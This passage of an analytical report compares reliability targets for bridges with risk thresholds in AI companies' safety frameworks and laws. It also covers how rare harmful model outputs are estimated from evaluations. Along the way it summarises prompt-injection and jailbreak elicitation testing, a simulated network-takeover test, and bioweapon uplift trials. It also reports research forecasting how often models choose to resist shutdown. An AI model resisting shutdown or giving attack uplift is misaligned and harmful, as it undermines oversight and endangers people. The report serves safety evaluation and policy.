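If the 50-year risk were spread evenly, each year would have 2% of it, or about 1 in 690,000. The concrete bridge has about 12% of its 50-year risk in the first year. In the extreme case of a bridge that carries only its own weight, all the risk falls at the start, so the one-year β equals the 50-year β. Traffic varies from year to year, so the second bridge comes closest to the independent case.

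Most designers never calculate β. They multiply loads and divide strengths by factors that code committees chose with these targets in mind. *Lifetime and annual structural reliability implicitly required by the Eurocodes* (2025) estimates the reliability that European designs achieve. On average, reliability exceeds the target, but it varies widely, and a non-negligible share of designs fall short.

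### The case for yearly limits

A fixed lifetime probability allows a higher yearly risk in a short-lived structure, just as it allows a higher yearly risk for workers on construction sites. With a lifetime reliability index (β) of 3.8, the annual chance of collapse is about 1 in 69,000 for a five-year building, 1 in 690,000 for a 50-year building and 1 in 1.4 million for a 100-year building.

Limits on the risk to individuals are usually annual for this reason. According to De Vries and colleagues, the Dutch standard for existing structures, NEN 8700, derives its minimum reliability from a maximum risk of death of 1 in 100,000 per person per year. The permitted chance of collapse is this figure divided by the chance that a person dies if the structure collapses. The annual limit is a β of 3.4, or about 1 in 3,000, for medium consequences and a β of 4.0, or about 1 in 32,000, for high consequences.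 These limits imply that a person's chance of dying in a collapse is about 3% and 30% respectively.

De Vries and colleagues also object that a lifetime target can hide a high risk in the last few years, the same problem as with a dike whose flood risk is rising. The steel bridge with metal fatigue meets the lifetime target even though its chance of failure rises from almost zero when it is new to about six times the 50-year average in the last year.

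Yearly limits are also easier to compare. In 2013, the Dutch highways authority had three targets for bridges, each covering a different period. The last column assumes that the risk is spread evenly.

| Bridge | β | Period | Chance over the period | Average chance in one year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New | 4.3 | 100 years | 1 in 117,000 | 1 in 12 million |
| Built before 2012 | 3.3 | 30 years | 1 in 2,100 | 1 in 62,000 |
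| Minimum, secondary roads | 2.5 | 15 years | 1 in 160 | 1 in 2,400 |

The chance of failure at the minimum level is about 700 times that of a new bridge when each is measured over its own period, and nearly 5,000 times when both are measured per year.

The fixed periods can also be too strict. NEN 8700 generally requires engineers to assess an old bridge for at least 15 more years, even if its owner plans to demolish it in five. De Vries and colleagues argue that this can waste money and materials on repairs. They propose one limit per class, which a bridge must meet in every remaining year. *Reliability levels obtained by Eurocode partial factor design* also recommends that EN 1990 switch to a one-year period.

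### The case for lifetime targets

The 1998 edition of the international standard ISO 2394 gives its general targets for the whole working life of a structure, however long that is. Economic reasoning supports this. Suppose that strengthening a bridge costs €100,000 and reduces the annual chance of collapse from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000, and that a collapse would cost €50 million. The expected saving is €4,500 a year, or €225,000 over 50 years, so the work is worth doing. If the bridge is temporary and will stand for only five years, the expected saving is €22,500, and the owner would do better to accept the higher risk.

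In a simple case, this reasoning leads exactly to a fixed lifetime probability. Let p be the annual chance of failure, n the number of years, C the cost of each extra unit of strength and F the cost of a failure. If every extra unit of strength reduces p by the same proportion k, the total expected cost is lowest when

n × p = C ÷ (k × F)

The left-hand side is approximately the lifetime probability, and the right-hand side does not depend on n. The best lifetime probability is therefore the same for a bridge that stands for five years as for one that stands for 50.

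Discounting weakens this result for long lives, because distant losses count for less today. At the 3% annual rate Holický uses, saving €1 a year is worth about €4.60 today over five years, €26 over 50 years and €32 over 100 years. Doubling the life from 50 to 100 years therefore lowers the best annual chance of failure by only about a fifth, instead of half. In his calculations for heritage buildings, the period and the discount rate mattered less than the costs of construction, failure and extra strength.

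Economic reasoning can also produce annual targets. The Joint Committee on Structural Safety's *Target Reliability* bases its one-year reliability indices on a comparison of costs and benefits, assuming that owners will always repair or rebuild what fails. For the most common design situation, it recommends an index (β) of 4.2, which corresponds to a failure probability of about 1 in 100,000 a year. It also lets designers lower the target for structures meant to last less than about ten years, which allows some of the extra yearly risk that an annual limit would otherwise prevent.

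The lifetime figure also matters to owners, since a bridge planned for 100 years is about twice as likely to collapse during its life as one planned for 50 years with the same annual chance of collapse. Supporters of annual limits can reply that people will need a crossing for the whole century either way, and that two successive 50-year bridges have about the same total risk as one 100-year bridge. This is a good answer for a public authority, but not for an investor who will own only one of the bridges.

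The proposed yearly limits would also allow some bridges to be less safe than they are now. De Vries and colleagues set each limit at the lowest β that each kind of bridge reaches in any year under the current rules, so that existing designs would still pass. For the middle class of structures this is 4.3, which suits the concrete bridge. But the steel bridge that mostly carries traffic currently has a β of at least 4.6 every year, so the new limit would allow about four times its present chance of failure in the worst year. A structure that stayed at 4.3 for 50 years would have about a 1 in 2,300 chance of failing, compared with 1 in 13,800 under the lifetime target. De Vries and colleagues accept this as a small break with current practice for the sake of a simpler rule.

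Supporters of lifetime targets can deal more easily with risks late in a structure's life. Owners can inspect and repair an ageing bridge, and EN 1990 allows lower targets for fatigue where inspection and repair are possible. A designer can also report the chance of failure in each year alongside the total, as Rootzén and Katz suggest for dikes. But if the owner has to keep the risk in the worst year below a certain level, the bridge has a yearly limit as well as a lifetime one.

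### Using both

Standards already combine lifetime and annual targets. ISO 2394 has lifetime targets that depend on the costs of safety and failure, but its limit for human safety is annual and becomes stricter as the expected number of deaths rises. With the strictest constants it recommends, a structure expected to kill five people if it collapsed may have at most a 4 in 10,000 chance of collapsing in a year.

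Many other targets leave their purpose unclear. *Target Reliability Levels in Present Standards* (Holický, Marková and Sýkora, 2014) found that some documents give a reliability index for one year, 50 years or a lifetime without properly linking it to the structure's working life. Someone designing a ten-year building can't tell whether to keep the same annual chance of failure as for a 50-year building or the same total chance. Keeping the same total would permit five times the yearly risk.

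For new structures the choice seldom affects anyone's safety, because adding strength at the design stage is cheap and economic targets are already strict. The EN 1990 target for homes and offices, 1 in 770,000 a year, is about 260 times stricter than the Dutch human-safety limit for existing structures of medium consequence. De Vries and colleagues found that the safety factors for an ordinary new structure hardly change when the target covers one year instead of 50. The largest change was in the factor for variable loads, which fell from 1.59 to 1.49.

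Strengthening an old structure costs much more than making a new one stronger, and the benefit lasts fewer years. *Economic and human safety reliability levels for existing structures* (2015) concludes that minimising costs for such structures leads to rather low reliability, and that human safety often becomes the deciding criterion. An owner who looked only at the total expected loss might reasonably leave a weak bridge open for its last five years, but the yearly limit on risk to life would require the owner to close or repair it.

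## Risk thresholds in AI companies' frameworks and in law

Limits for aircraft and reactors combine a number with a unit of exposure, such as a flight-hour or a reactor-year. AI companies' safety frameworks, in which they explain how they manage catastrophic risks, rarely contain either. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. They could base these thresholds on a model's capabilities, estimates of risk or other factors. Most chose capability thresholds, abilities that trigger extra safeguards. Lawmakers in Europe and the United States have since based rules on the frameworks without adding a numerical limit on risk.

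### Current frameworks and laws

A complete risk threshold has a likelihood, a severity and an exposure window. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026. In May, OpenAI (2026) still described its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) as the foundation of its approach. Google DeepMind (2025) revised its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. Developers of general-purpose models can use the EU's voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are laws on the most advanced models.

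| Document | Likelihood | Severity | Exposure window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Attackers should not become "significantly more likely" to cause catastrophe | For novel weapons, "comparable to or worse than those of COVID-19" | None |
| OpenAI, version 2 | No figure | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | None |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | Part of "expected harm", with no figure | "Severe scale" | None |
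| EU code of practice | Developers estimate it and set their own limits | Developers estimate it | No fixed period |
| SB 53 | "Foreseeable and material risk" | Over 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident | None |
| RAISE Act | No figure | Same numbers as SB 53 | None |

Most of the numbers concern severity, and they differ widely. OpenAI's threshold for economic damage is hundreds of times higher than California's. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in its ordinary sense and addresses the definition in California's SB 53 in separate documents. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* with the new laws in mind, and the framework covers "foreseeable and material risks of severe harm", wording close to California's.

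The numbers in SB 53 determine which harms count, but the law doesn't limit how likely those harms may be. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that California can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework. A company whose framework has no numerical limit on risk therefore can't be fined for exceeding one. The EU code goes further by requiring developers to estimate both the probability and the severity of harm, but they may do so in words, and each developer decides how much risk is acceptable.

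Google DeepMind's wording comes closest to a risk threshold because it refers to expected harm, which combines probability and severity. But it is unclear whether "severe scale" describes the expected harm or the harm if it occurs. A 1 in 10,000 chance of 100,000 deaths is severe if the phrase describes the harm if it occurs, but the expected harm is only ten deaths.

Stelling and colleagues scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn partly from aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. The researchers found that companies often relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions.

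Anthropic has moved further from an absolute limit. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* says that the first version of the policy set out safeguards to keep catastrophic risk acceptable, and committed the company to pause if it couldn't put them in place. Since February 2026 the policy has separated the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not promise to follow alone. Anthropic argues that total risk depends on every developer, and that a careful company's pause could leave the least careful developers in the lead.

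Anthropic still promises to analyse the absolute risk that remains after safeguards, in reports every three to six months. If a report relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the risk from other companies' models, the company's board and an independent trust must approve it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* warns that developers measure this "marginal risk" against different baselines, including human performance. Even if ten companies use the same baseline and each adds a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe a year, together they add about 1 in 1,000 a year.

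### Using risk thresholds to set capability thresholds

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, by Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung, proposes using risk thresholds to set capability thresholds. A company or regulator first decides how much risk is acceptable. It then builds a risk model, which traces the steps from a capability to the harm, and uses it to set the capability threshold at the level where the risk would exceed that limit. Earthquake engineers similarly work backwards from an acceptable chance of collapse to the shaking a building must withstand.

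Suppose a company accepts an extra 1 in 10,000 chance per year that someone uses its model to cause a particular catastrophe. In its risk assessment, the company assumes that 50 people a year will try and that safeguards will stop 90% of them from getting useful help. The model can then add at most 1 in 50,000 to the chance of success of each of the other five. Experts then have to judge which test results correspond to that much help. If the safeguards stop only 80%, ten people get help and the permitted increase falls to 1 in 100,000 each. Whether a capability is acceptable can therefore depend on the safeguards.

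The limit also has to specify which dangers it covers. The paper's example is American rocket launches, which once had separate limits of 30 in a million each for debris, toxic gas and blast. Regulators replaced these with one limit of 100 in a million for all three combined, which left the total almost unchanged. A company that applied the combined limit to each danger separately would allow three times as much total risk.

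Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung suggest that a 12-month exposure window might suit the business cycle, but point out that developing a biological weapon can take several years. If the window covers only harm that occurs within 12 months of release, it would exclude an attack that took years to prepare. One solution would be to count every attack that the model makes possible during a year of use, even if the attack happens later.

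"Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI" recommends that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds for now, because tests of capabilities are more reliable than estimates of risk. It recommends using risk thresholds to inform the capability thresholds, but not to determine them. Companies have been slow to use risk thresholds even in this limited way. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet specify in much detail, in advance, which evaluations will show that a model has passed a risk threshold, so its policy is to ask for a strong argument instead.

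### Expected harm from cyberattacks

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, tried to translate the companies' wording into a common unit. For each type of attack, they calculate:

expected harm per year = N × P × h

Here N is the number of attempts per year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h is the average harm from a successful attempt. The harm due to AI is the expected harm with AI minus the expected harm without it, added up over all types of attack.

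Their main example is Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026. They start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year without AI's help, and divide it among ten types of attack. For phishing, they assume 80 million attempts a year and average damage of $10,000 from each success. They then assume that AI adds 20% more attempts, of which 12% succeed:

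16 million × 0.12 × $10,000 = $19.2 billion a year

This counts only the additional attempts. If AI also raised the success rate of existing attempts from the 10% baseline to 12%, the increase would be $35.2 billion.

Over all ten types, the extra damage comes to $67.9 billion a year if the public can use the model through an API, the interface that connects it to other software. Anterola and colleagues adjust this figure for other forms of access:

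| Access | Extra expected damage per year |
|---|---|
| Anyone can download and modify the model | $135.8 billion |
| Public API | $67.9 billion |
| Public API with safety filters | $39.3 billion |
| API for vetted users | $0.32 billion |
| Company staff only | Under $0.01 billion |

They compare these figures with $1 billion a year, a reference point taken from SB 53. To stay below it, safeguards would have to reduce the exposure from a public API by about 98.5%. But the success rates, the extra attempts and the effects of restricting access are mostly the researchers' own assumptions. They are most confident in the result for a public API, which stays above $1 billion even if cybercrime costs only $100 billion a year. The figure for vetted users could easily change with better data on how often attackers pass the vetting.

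The total also leaves out AI's benefits to defenders. About 73% of the total comes from common attacks such as phishing and simple malware, where the researchers expect defensive AI to help most. If defences cancelled three-quarters of that part, $30.7 billion would remain.

A limit of $1 billion a year would not distinguish Mythos Preview from much weaker models. In the same calculation, even a model that cannot complete a complex intrusion adds $49.9 billion, nearly all from the common attacks. Anterola and colleagues therefore base their proposed threshold on a test of a 32-step takeover of a simulated corporate network. A model would need stronger safeguards if it completed the whole attack even once within a fixed computing budget and number of attempts. They acknowledge that this trigger does not depend on the dollar figures, so the expected-harm calculation shows why the capability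 matters but does not determine the threshold.

The test would still make companies easier to compare. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the attack in 2 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI applied the safeguards that its framework requires for "High" cyber capability. Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10, but Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold, and version 3.4 of the policy still has none.

The comparison with SB 53 also mixes two exposure windows, because the $67.9 billion is a total for a year and the law's $1 billion refers to a single incident. The paper's assumptions allow an estimate of how often such an incident would occur. Of its ten types of attack, only disruption of critical infrastructure and attacks on a national scale cause more than $1 billion in damage on average. The model adds 0.0024 successful attacks a year of the first type and 0.00024 of the second, or about one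 in 380 years combined.

That return period is probably too long, because other attacks can sometimes do far more damage than their average. The model also adds 0.35 successful attacks a year on software suppliers, with average damage of $500 million. If one in ten of these exceeded $1 billion, the return period for all incidents above $1 billion would fall to about 27 years. Whether the model meets a limit on catastrophic incidents depends almost entirely on how damage is spread among incidents, which barely affects the annual total.

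### Missing evidence for biology

Anterola and colleagues use the same formula for biological attacks, with casualties instead of dollars, but give no result. Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that there are no records to estimate N or P from. The harm from a successful attack, h, is also hypothetical. Experts can estimate all three, but nobody can check the estimates against past attacks.

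Tests of AI models don't fill the gap, because some measure knowledge models already have and others cover only one stage of an attack. An attacker has to complete every stage to succeed, so P is the product of the chances of completing each one. Suppose planning has a 50% chance of success and two kinds of practical work have a 5% chance each. The chance of completing all three is then 0.125%, and an AI model that made planning certain to succeed would raise it only to 0.25%.

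This reassurance depends on the practical stages remaining difficult. Anterola and colleagues cite evidence that automated laboratories and biological design tools are making some of these stages easier. There may also be several ways to complete a stage, and an attacker needs only one to work.

Anthropic has run trials to measure how much its models help people write plans for such work. Participants' scores were 1.82 times as high with Claude Opus 4 as without it, and 1.97 times as high with Claude Opus 4.5. But the trials were small, and a later model was judged slightly less helpful. A higher score can't be converted directly into a higher chance of an attack. Even if a model doubled that chance, the new chance could be 2 in a million or 2 in 100, depending on the baseline.

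The researchers describe a possible threshold that depends on experts first estimating how AI affects each difficult stage. For example, a model could cross it if it at least doubled the chance of a successful attack at the 90th percentile of simulated scenarios. They decline to use the threshold without those estimates, which is better than inventing a number to match the one for cyberattacks.

### A limit on the pace of progress

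For AI that automates AI research, Anterola and colleagues measure the speed of progress instead of harm. Anthropic's threshold includes a doubling of the rate of progress, defined as two years' progress in one. OpenAI's highest threshold requires progress five times as fast as in 2024, sustained for several months. Three months at five times the normal rate gives 15 months' progress, a gain of 12 months, which is the same gain as from a year at double the rate.

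The paper therefore proposes a common threshold of improvement at five times the earlier trend for at least three months. By its calculation, Anthropic's models improved at about 2.7 times the trend in the 134 days before the release of Mythos Preview. This threshold specifies a definite period, unlike the thresholds for weapons, but no probability or severity, because it doesn't measure harm.

### Nuclear failure rates and the "Compton constant"

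The computer scientist Stuart Russell has compared the risks that AI companies take with the failure rates that regulators permit for nuclear power stations. This is a useful challenge to companies that have no numerical limit. But a nuclear limit applies to one reactor for one year, and AI has no obvious equivalent of a reactor. The unit could be a model, a company or the whole industry.

The harms also differ. Damage to a reactor core may kill nobody, while Russell is concerned with the loss of human control over AI, possibly followed by extinction. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* cites a survey in which the most lenient limit for an accident that kills 1,000 people is one in a million a year, or 0.001 expected deaths a year. To keep expected deaths from extinction at that level, with a population of 8 billion, the limit would have to be about 1 in 8 trillion a year. No company could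 demonstrate that it met such a limit, but the calculation shows how lenient an ordinary nuclear failure rate would be for extinction.

Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns for AI safety, proposes that companies calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that a race to build advanced AI ends in a loss of human control. He has put it above 90%. This is a probability over the whole race, so it can't be compared directly with an annual nuclear limit. If the race lasted five years at a constant annual risk, a 90% probability would mean about 37% a year. Over 20 years, it would mean about 11% a year. Both are more than a thousand times the American goal for reactor core damage, 1 in 10,000 a year, so Tegmark's estimate is far above that goal whether the race lasts five years or 20. The length of the race would matter much more for an estimate close to the goal.

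The name refers to Arthur Compton, who led part of the American atomic bomb project. Some of its physicists wondered whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. The writer Pearl Buck reported in 1959 that Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of this had exceeded about three in a million. That threshold specified a likelihood and a severity, and its exposure window was presumably the first explosion.

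Compton's figure of three in a million reflected uncertainty about physics. Either nuclear explosions could ignite the atmosphere or they couldn't, and the first test provided most of the answer. It would therefore be wrong to treat the figure as a rate per explosion, which would imply a total chance of about 0.6% over the roughly 2,000 nuclear tests countries have carried out. Part of the risk from AI may be similar. If a method of controlling advanced systems has a fundamental flaw, the danger may be greatest when developers first depend on it. A constant annual rate would then understate the risk at the start.

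### Harms that can happen only once

Human extinction can have a return period even though it can't recur, but the name "mean recurrence interval" doesn't fit it, and neither does the usual way of estimating one, which is to count past events. A few years without a catastrophe provide little evidence about a small risk, since even a 50% chance each year would leave a 6% chance of four years without one. Nobody would be left to record an extinction, either.

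An event that can happen only once can still have a hazard rate, because the rate describes only the time before it happens. The rate converts to a probability over several years in the same way whether or not the event could happen again. For a harm that can't recur, the expected number of events equals the probability that it happens.

For a catastrophe that may never happen, a probability over a stated period is clearer than an average waiting time. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 2% a year for ten years, after which reliable safeguards reduce it to zero. The total chance of catastrophe is 18%, but the average wait is infinite because there is an 82% chance that it never happens. Calling this a "50-year event" would correctly describe the rate during those ten years but would be badly misleading about the total risk.

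### Objections to numerical thresholds

The most serious objection is that the risk estimates are too unreliable. AI has caused few large accidents to learn from, and developers don't fully understand why their systems fail. The relevant knowledge is also split between companies, which know most about their models, and governments, which know more about potential attackers. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* acknowledges this problem and therefore doesn't recommend basing release decisions on risk estimates alone.

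A weak estimate can be good enough for some decisions. In the cyber calculation, a public API stays above $1 billion a year across a tenfold range of cybercrime costs, but the result doesn't show whether vetted access is safe enough. A company that sets a capability threshold without estimating the risk doesn't avoid the uncertainty. It still has to make assumptions about attackers and safeguards, and these are harder for outsiders to see.

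A precise number can also make a poor estimate look more reliable than it is. A company that wants to release a model has a reason to choose assumptions that keep the estimate just below the limit. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung suggest using outside assessors and having different people estimate each step of an attack, so that none of them controls the final figure. This makes deliberate manipulation harder but doesn't correct for optimism that the assessors share. If five assessors each put their step at half its true probability, the combined estimate is 1/32 of the true probability. Regulators would need to check the assumptions and the range of plausible results as well as the final figure.

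Others object that general-purpose AI, like electricity, has too many uses for its developer to answer for them all. The usual reply is to limit the threshold's scope, for example by covering only large-scale harm from single events and leaving out harm for which another company that builds on the model is responsible. This makes the calculation more manageable, but millions of small frauds would not count towards the limit and would need a separate one.

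Someone has to decide how much risk from AI is acceptable, and other industries offer no agreed level. In the survey of limits for accidents that kill 1,000 people, the strictest limit is 100,000 times lower than the most lenient. Any limit for AI also requires weighing possible deaths against benefits that may go to other people. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung argue that companies already make this judgement whenever they release a model, but that regulators have more legitimacy to make it. American nuclear regulators consulted the public when they set their safety goals, and an AI regulator could do the same. It could also set a limit for the whole industry, which no single company has the authority to divide among its competitors.

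## Failure rates in AI evaluations and the chance of harm across a deployment

AI companies' safety frameworks contain few numbers, but the tests they run before releasing a model produce many. Most are failure rates, the share of test queries that led to a harmful answer or action. An evaluation tolerance is the highest failure rate a developer will accept at release. The table compares tolerances of one failure in a million queries and one in 100,000, again assuming independent queries and a constant rate.

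| Queries | Expected failures at 1 in a million | Chance of at least one | Expected failures at 1 in 100,000 | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1.0% | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% | 10 | 99.995% |
| 10 million | 10 | 99.995% | 100 | Practically 100% |

Over 10,000 queries, the looser tolerance makes a failure almost ten times as likely. Over ten million queries, a failure is nearly certain under either tolerance, but the looser one allows 90 more failures.

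### Counting failures

The chance of at least one failure passes 99% once the expected number of failures reaches about five, and it hardly changes after that. It is therefore useless for lesser harms that happen every day, so the developer has to count those instead. Keeping the chance of a catastrophic failure at 1% over ten million queries would require a maximum failure rate of about one in a billion per query.

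In a footnote to *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) confuse the expected number of harmful outputs with the probability of at least one. They consider a model that receives a million queries a day, each with at least a one in a million chance of a harmful output, and correctly conclude that it will produce at least one harmful output a day on average. But they support this with the formula for the probability of at least one harmful output, which they approximate as the number of queries times the rate, or 1. That approximation works only when the product is small. If the rate is exactly one in a million, the chance of at least one harmful output on a given day is 63%.

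An example from mental health shows why lesser harms need to be counted. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) tested how AI models respond to American teenagers in distress. In scenarios about suicide attempts that caused injury, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 both fell short of a good response 12.5% of the time. But they estimated about 14 times as much potential harm from the OpenAI model, mainly because they put ChatGPT's share of use at 59% and Claude's at 3%. The estimate relies on assumptions about how often teenagers seek such advice, so it is only illustrative. But the chance that at least one teenager gets a poor response is practically 100% for both models, so it would not distinguish them.

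The same paper turns a failure rate into money. GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, failed on 0.6% of test prompts that tried to trick it into infringing copyright. Yu and colleagues imagine a platform with 1,000 daily users, who send about 3.65 million queries a year, and assume that 1% of these are such attempts. That gives about 220 failures a year. If 0.2% of failures lead to a legal claim, and a typical award is about $32,000, the expected cost is

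3.65 million × 0.01 × 0.006 × 0.002 × $32,000 ≈ $14,000 a year

The researchers round each factor to a power of ten and get $10,000. The 1% is probably too high, since most attempts to trick a model have nothing to do with copyright. The $32,000 is probably too low, because a few awards in the millions pull the average far above the typical case. Even so, a rough annual cost is more useful to the company than knowing that at least one infringement is nearly certain.

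### What a test without failures shows

A developer can't confirm a tolerance of one in a million by testing a few hundred queries. Suppose that a model passes n tests without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)^n. Statisticians usually look for the highest rate that would still give a clean result 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p. So np is about 3, and

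p ≈ 3/n

After n tests without a failure, the developer can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three.

Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5, a model from July 2026, on 300 election-related requests that break the company's usage policy, and the model declined them all. By the rule of three, its failure rate on similar requests could still be as high as 1%. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on the same model failed in all 129 scenarios of a browser test. By the same rule, attacks could still succeed in up to 2.3% of similar scenarios.

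To support a tolerance of one in a million, a developer would need three million tests in a row without a failure. A model whose true failure rate was exactly one in a million would pass only 5% of the time. To have a 95% chance of passing, a model would need a rate of about 1 in 60 million. The developer could allow a failure or two, but would then need more tests. With one failure in n tests, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 4.7/n, and with two it is 6.3/n.

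The rule also assumes that the tests are independent samples of the queries that matter. Anthropic's longer election test has 120 conversations, produced by running 12 scenarios ten times each. If the model handles one scenario badly, it may do so in most of the ten runs. Passing all 120 would not support a bound of 2.5% on the model's failure rate in new scenarios, because the test covers only 12 scenarios.

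### Extrapolating from the worst test queries

Recording only whether each query passed or failed discards useful information, because passes that came close to failing are clues to what will happen with more queries. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these near misses to forecast failures.

Language models generate text partly at random, so the same query can produce a refusal one time and a harmful answer the next. Jones and colleagues call the chance that a query produces a particular behaviour the query's elicitation probability. If the elicitation probability of a harmful answer is 1 in 500, a tester who tries the query once will almost certainly not see that answer.

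They use these probabilities to calculate three measures of risk for a deployment of n queries. The worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among them. The behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold, such as 50%. The aggregate risk is the chance that at least one query produces the behaviour when the model answers each of them once:

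1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p_n)

This is the lifetime exceedance probability that Hintermaier and Lin calculated for hurricane winds, with queries in place of years.

The three measures can rank models differently. Suppose model A has a 1 in 2,000 chance of failing on each query, while model B never fails on 9,999 out of 10,000 queries but fails 90% of the time on the remaining one.

| Over 10,000 queries | Model A | Model B |
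|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 0.05% | 90% |
| Behaviour frequency, threshold of 50% | None | 1 in 10,000 |
| Aggregate risk | 99.3% | 90% |
| Expected failures | 5 | 0.9 |

Model B is the greater worry if people can find its bad query and share it. If they can't, model A will cause more harm.

To forecast these measures, Jones and colleagues need to know how bad the worst queries get as the number of queries grows. They define a level, Q(n), that one query in n reaches or exceeds. This is a return level counted in queries instead of years. A test of 1,000 queries will seldom contain one that reaches Q(100,000), just as a short river record seldom contains a 1,000-year flood.

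Suppose that one test query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁴, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻³. The size of the exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 4 to 3. To extrapolate, the method assumes that it keeps shrinking by a quarter each time the number of queries grows tenfold.

| One query in | Exponent | Elicitation probability of at least |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (from the test) | 4 | 0.01% |
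| 1,000 (from the test) | 3 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 2.25 | 0.6% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1.69 | 2.1% |
| 1 million (forecast) | 1.27 | 5.4% |

In this example, −log₁₀ Q(n) = 7.1 × n^(−0.125). The forecast probability rises with n but cannot exceed 100%, because the right-hand side of the equation never falls below zero. The researchers take the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test, apply a logarithm twice, and fit a straight line.

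The straight line comes from extreme value theory. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in large samples follow one of three types of distribution, and the method assumes the type named after Gumbel, the flood statistician. Jones and colleagues support this choice with an analogy to how language models improve during training, but they don't prove it. Wind engineers face the same difficulty when they choose the shape of the upper tail.

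### How accurate the forecasts were

In their main experiment, Jones and colleagues used 100,000 machine-written queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They measured elicitation probabilities for two Claude models from 2024 and for the same models before safety training. They then used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the risk from the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000.

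The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The researchers also fitted a bell curve to all the test queries (after the same double logarithm), so that ordinary queries influenced the forecast as much as extreme ones. The bell curve had an average error of 2.4 powers of ten, compared with 1.7 for the tail method.

An average error of 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, seems hard to reconcile with 72% of forecasts falling within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must miss by an average of at least 3.5 powers of ten, or a factor of about 3,000. Many of these misses were probably on tiny probabilities, since the average error was below two percentage points. But the difference between one in a billion and one in a million could still matter a great deal over a billion queries.

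Underestimates are the more dangerous mistake because they make a model look safer than it is. The tail method underestimated the worst-query risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve. Jones and colleagues note that an unbiased method would underestimate half the time. But their forecast is Q(n), and even a perfect forecast of Q(n) would underestimate the worst of n queries 63% of the time, for the same reason that a 100-year flood has a 63% chance of occurring in a century. The 34% rate suggests that the fitted line tends to run too high, which is an error on the safe side.

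Forecasts of aggregate risk matter most for a limit on the whole deployment. From tests of 1,000 queries, the tail method predicted the aggregate risk over 10,000 to 500,000 queries with an average error of 1.3 powers of ten, compared with 2.5 for the bell curve. The error grew slightly with deployment size. The researchers had only 100,000 queries per substance, so they reused some to simulate larger deployments, which slightly understates the true risk. They also found that aggregate risk can be high even when no single query has a high elicitation probability, as with model A.

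An error of 1.3 powers of ten is a factor of about 20. If a developer accepts a 1% chance of failure over the deployment and the forecast is exactly 1%, a typical error would mean the true chance is 0.05% or 20%. By comparison, one standard error in the estimate for a 10,000-year wind changes the return period by a factor of about four. The forecast is still accurate enough to distinguish a one-in-a-million risk from a 10% risk, but not to decide on release when the forecast risk is close to the accepted limit.

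Most of these results use the probability of one exact sentence as a stand-in for all harmful answers, because it is quick to compute. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key word. The forecasts there were much closer, off by an average of 0.17 powers of ten. In three-quarters of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst query's probability would exceed 50%.

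The method also worked on queries that were not attempts at misuse. Jones and colleagues gave a model 100,000 sets of background instructions, such as a role as a business or medical assistant. They forecast how likely the model was, under the worst set, to choose options such as resisting shutdown in multiple-choice questions. The average error was five percentage points, compared with 12 for the bell curve. The error was 14 points where no instructions in the test had made the model more than 50% likely to choose such an option, which is when a developer most needs a forecast. A model's multiple-choice answers may also differ from what it does in practice.

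Jones and colleagues are optimistic about much larger deployments, and argue that forecasting for billions of queries requires only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic scale. Their experiments extrapolate at most three powers of ten beyond the test. Going from 1,000 queries to a billion requires six, and they report that overestimates grow with the length of the forecast. They also suggest updating the forecast from real queries after release, which seems safer because each update shortens the extrapolation.

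### Asking the same question 10,000 times

Angell and colleagues focus on the randomness in a model's answers. They gave five small, openly available models 313 harmful requests, without any special wording to bypass the safeguards. They first took one answer to each request, with the model always choosing the most likely next word, and then took 10,000 answers to each with the usual randomness.

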